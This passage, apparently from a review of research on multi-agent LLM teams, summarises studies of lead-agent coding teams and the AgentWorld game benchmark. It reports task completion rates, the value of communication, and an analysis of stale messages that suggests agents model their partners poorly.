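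A lead agent can also remove the need for the other agents to model each other. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (Vals AI, 2026) examined coding teams in which a lead agent hands out parts of a job and assembles the results. These teams, built on GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as a single agent. Their scores differed significantly from a single agent's in only one of four comparisons.

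### Stale messages in a game world

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game. The tasks require different skills (for example, miners supply a smelter, who supplies a smith), and the agents can coordinate only by chat. Gemini 3 Flash completed 52% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20%. These are mostly small, inexpensive models, and the best current models may do better.

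Communication helped. Gemini 3 Flash agents completed 23% of tasks when they could not send messages, and 18% when they had a shared plan written by people but no messages. Without messages, they couldn't find out that a teammate had fallen behind or adjust the plan. When one agent could read every message and direct the team, success rose to 60%.

Shu and colleagues infer that better communication would help but that much of the difficulty lies in long-term planning. The all-seeing agent may help less than it appears to. Its 60% completion rate is consistent with a subset of 35 tasks, on which the same model completed 54% with ordinary chat. If Shu and colleagues used that subset, the gain was only two tasks. The comparison also doesn't show how much perfect knowledge of teammates' beliefs would help, because reading every message is different from knowing what every agent has seen.

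The best evidence of poor partner modelling comes from the agents' messages. In Gemini 3 Flash's games, 38% of communication errors were stale or redundant messages, such as asking a wizard "do you have the sticks now?" after the wizard had made the staff. Shu and colleagues suggest that the sender had misunderstood or mispredicted its teammate's situation. It might equally have forgotten an earlier message announcing the staff, in which case the error came from its own knowledge of the game. Asking the sender, just before it writes the message, what it believes about the staff would help distinguish these explanations.
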